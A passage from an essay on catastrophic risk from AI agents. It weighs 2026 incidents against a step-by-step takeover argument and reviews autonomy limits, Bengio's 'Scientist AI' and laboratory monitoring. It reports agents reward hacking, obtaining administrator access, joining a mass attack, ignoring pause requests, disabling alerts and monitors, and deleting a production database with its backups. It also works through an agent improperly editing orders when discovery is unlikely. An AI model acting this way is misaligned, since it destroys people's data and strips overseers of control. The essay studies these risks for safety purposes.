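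According to Sienicki and Sienicki, such an outcome requires four steps: a failure has serious effects in the real world, it spreads widely, people fail to stop it, and it causes a catastrophe from which civilisation cannot recover. An argument for the outcome needs separate evidence for each step, because proof that AI can cause severe disruption does not prove that it can cause human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate how likely the outcome is.

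The 2026 incidents provide evidence for the early steps in this argument and almost none for the later ones:

| Step in the argument | Evidence so far | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| More capable systems overstep in more serious ways | OpenAI reports more complex reward hacks | A trend across models in comparable tests |
| Agents gain a wider action scope | Agents obtained administrator access at two companies | Control of systems on which many lives depend |
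| Many agents act together | About 700 agents joined one attack | Cooperation that is stable over a long period |
| They do irreversible damage | Agents have leaked data and deleted a database with its backups | Permanent damage to a whole society |
| People can't stop them | Detection took days or months, and agents regained internet access after a repair | Agents that kept going despite a determined effort to shut them down |
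| Humanity can't recover | None | Every part of this step |

The evidence about many agents is the most striking, but it is mixed. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have. Some agents risked failing their own task to produce information for the others. But the agents got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause and sometimes came into open conflict.

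The July agents also weren't pursuing anything as ambitious as control of society. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). This is only partly reassuring, since a system can do great damage without being hostile if its goal leaves out something important. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover whether these agents would have caused more severe harm under different circumstances, which is perhaps the most important question for the argument.

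Any single figure for the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on the later steps. If each of the six steps in the table had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the probability of the whole sequence would be about 1.6%. At 80% each, it would be about 26%. Nobody has data that could settle whether 50% or 80% is closer for the last two steps. The steps also affect one another, since a much more capable system might gain more access and be harder to stop.

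Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a slower route to permanent loss of control that doesn't need an attack. People could keep transferring decisions to AI systems until they had no realistic way to take them back. An accounts department whose last experienced clerk has retired would be a very small example, although the company can still hire an accountant. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone isn't permanent loss of control while people can revise the arrangement.

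### A limit on full autonomy

People who agree that agents overstep still disagree about what to do. Mitchell and colleagues argue that fully autonomous agents should not be developed, because a system free to write and run code beyond predefined constraints could override human control. In their view, the advantage of semi-autonomous systems over fully autonomous ones depends on the tasks and on what people do to stay involved.

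The main problem with a rule against fully autonomous agents is deciding which agents it covers. OpenAI's agents had predefined constraints, namely sandboxes and instructions, so they would have counted as semi-autonomous when the tests started. They stopped fitting that description only when the constraints failed. The rule would therefore have to cover how well constraints hold under pressure, which is much harder to inspect than whether they exist. If Branwen is right about competition, developers will also have a strong incentive to claim that their systems are only semi-autonomous.

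### An AI that doesn't act

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a different kind of system, called "Scientist AI", which has no goals of its own in the world and is meant to explain observations instead of acting on them. One part generates theories that could account for the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts represent uncertainty explicitly, so the system answers with probabilities rather than confident statements. Bengio and his colleagues suggest using it for scientific research and as a guardrail that estimates whether an action proposed by an AI agent would cause harm.

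In the accounts department, a Scientist AI could estimate the probability that the four missing chairs arrived under another number. As a guardrail, it could estimate the probability that a proposed change would make an order false, and block the change if the probability was above, say, 1%. It wouldn't write to the supplier or release the payment.

The main objection to this proposal is that someone still has to act on the system's answers, and the easiest way to do so is to let software do it. A developer could ask the system which step is most likely to settle the invoice, have a program carry out that step, and ask again with the result. Together, the system and the program would form an agent. The proposal therefore requires control over how people use the system as well as how they build it. It is most attractive for high-stakes questions, where a person would want to make the final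 decision anyway and a delay does much less harm than a mistake.

### Deployment with stronger safeguards

The large laboratories have mostly continued to develop and deploy agents while adding safeguards, with some pauses. After the July attack, OpenAI paused some of its training, isolated its sandboxes more strictly and extended its monitoring of the models' reasoning to more training runs and tests. In a separate trial, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases and reported that a new monitoring system caught considerably more unwanted actions. It judged all the actions the system missed to be of low severity.

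OpenAI is also changing what its models learn to do with an impossible task. Its new graders reward a model for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The invoice agent's score could work in a similar way. Suppose it earns 1 point for closing a mismatch and 0.9 for passing a difficult case to a clerk, but loses 1 point if someone discovers that it has edited an order improperly. If the probability of discovery is q, editing the order earns on average

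(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q.

This is less than 0.9 whenever q is above 5%, so even an occasional check would make it better to pass the case to a clerk. But a score like this also favours edits that are hard to discover, so the checks have to improve along with the agent.

The laboratories' whole approach has the same weakness. Replaying old cases shows that a monitor can catch behaviour its designers already know about, but, as OpenAI acknowledges, the next incident may look different. Agents can also disable the monitors. In October, more than a month after OpenAI announced its new safeguards, its agents switched off alerts and removed a monitor during routine work. Laboratories that sell agents also judge for themselves whether their safeguards are good enough to keep selling them.

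An agent can also do damage before anyone has time to intervene. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is much faster than 83 days, but the coding agent that deleted a company's production database and backups took about nine seconds.
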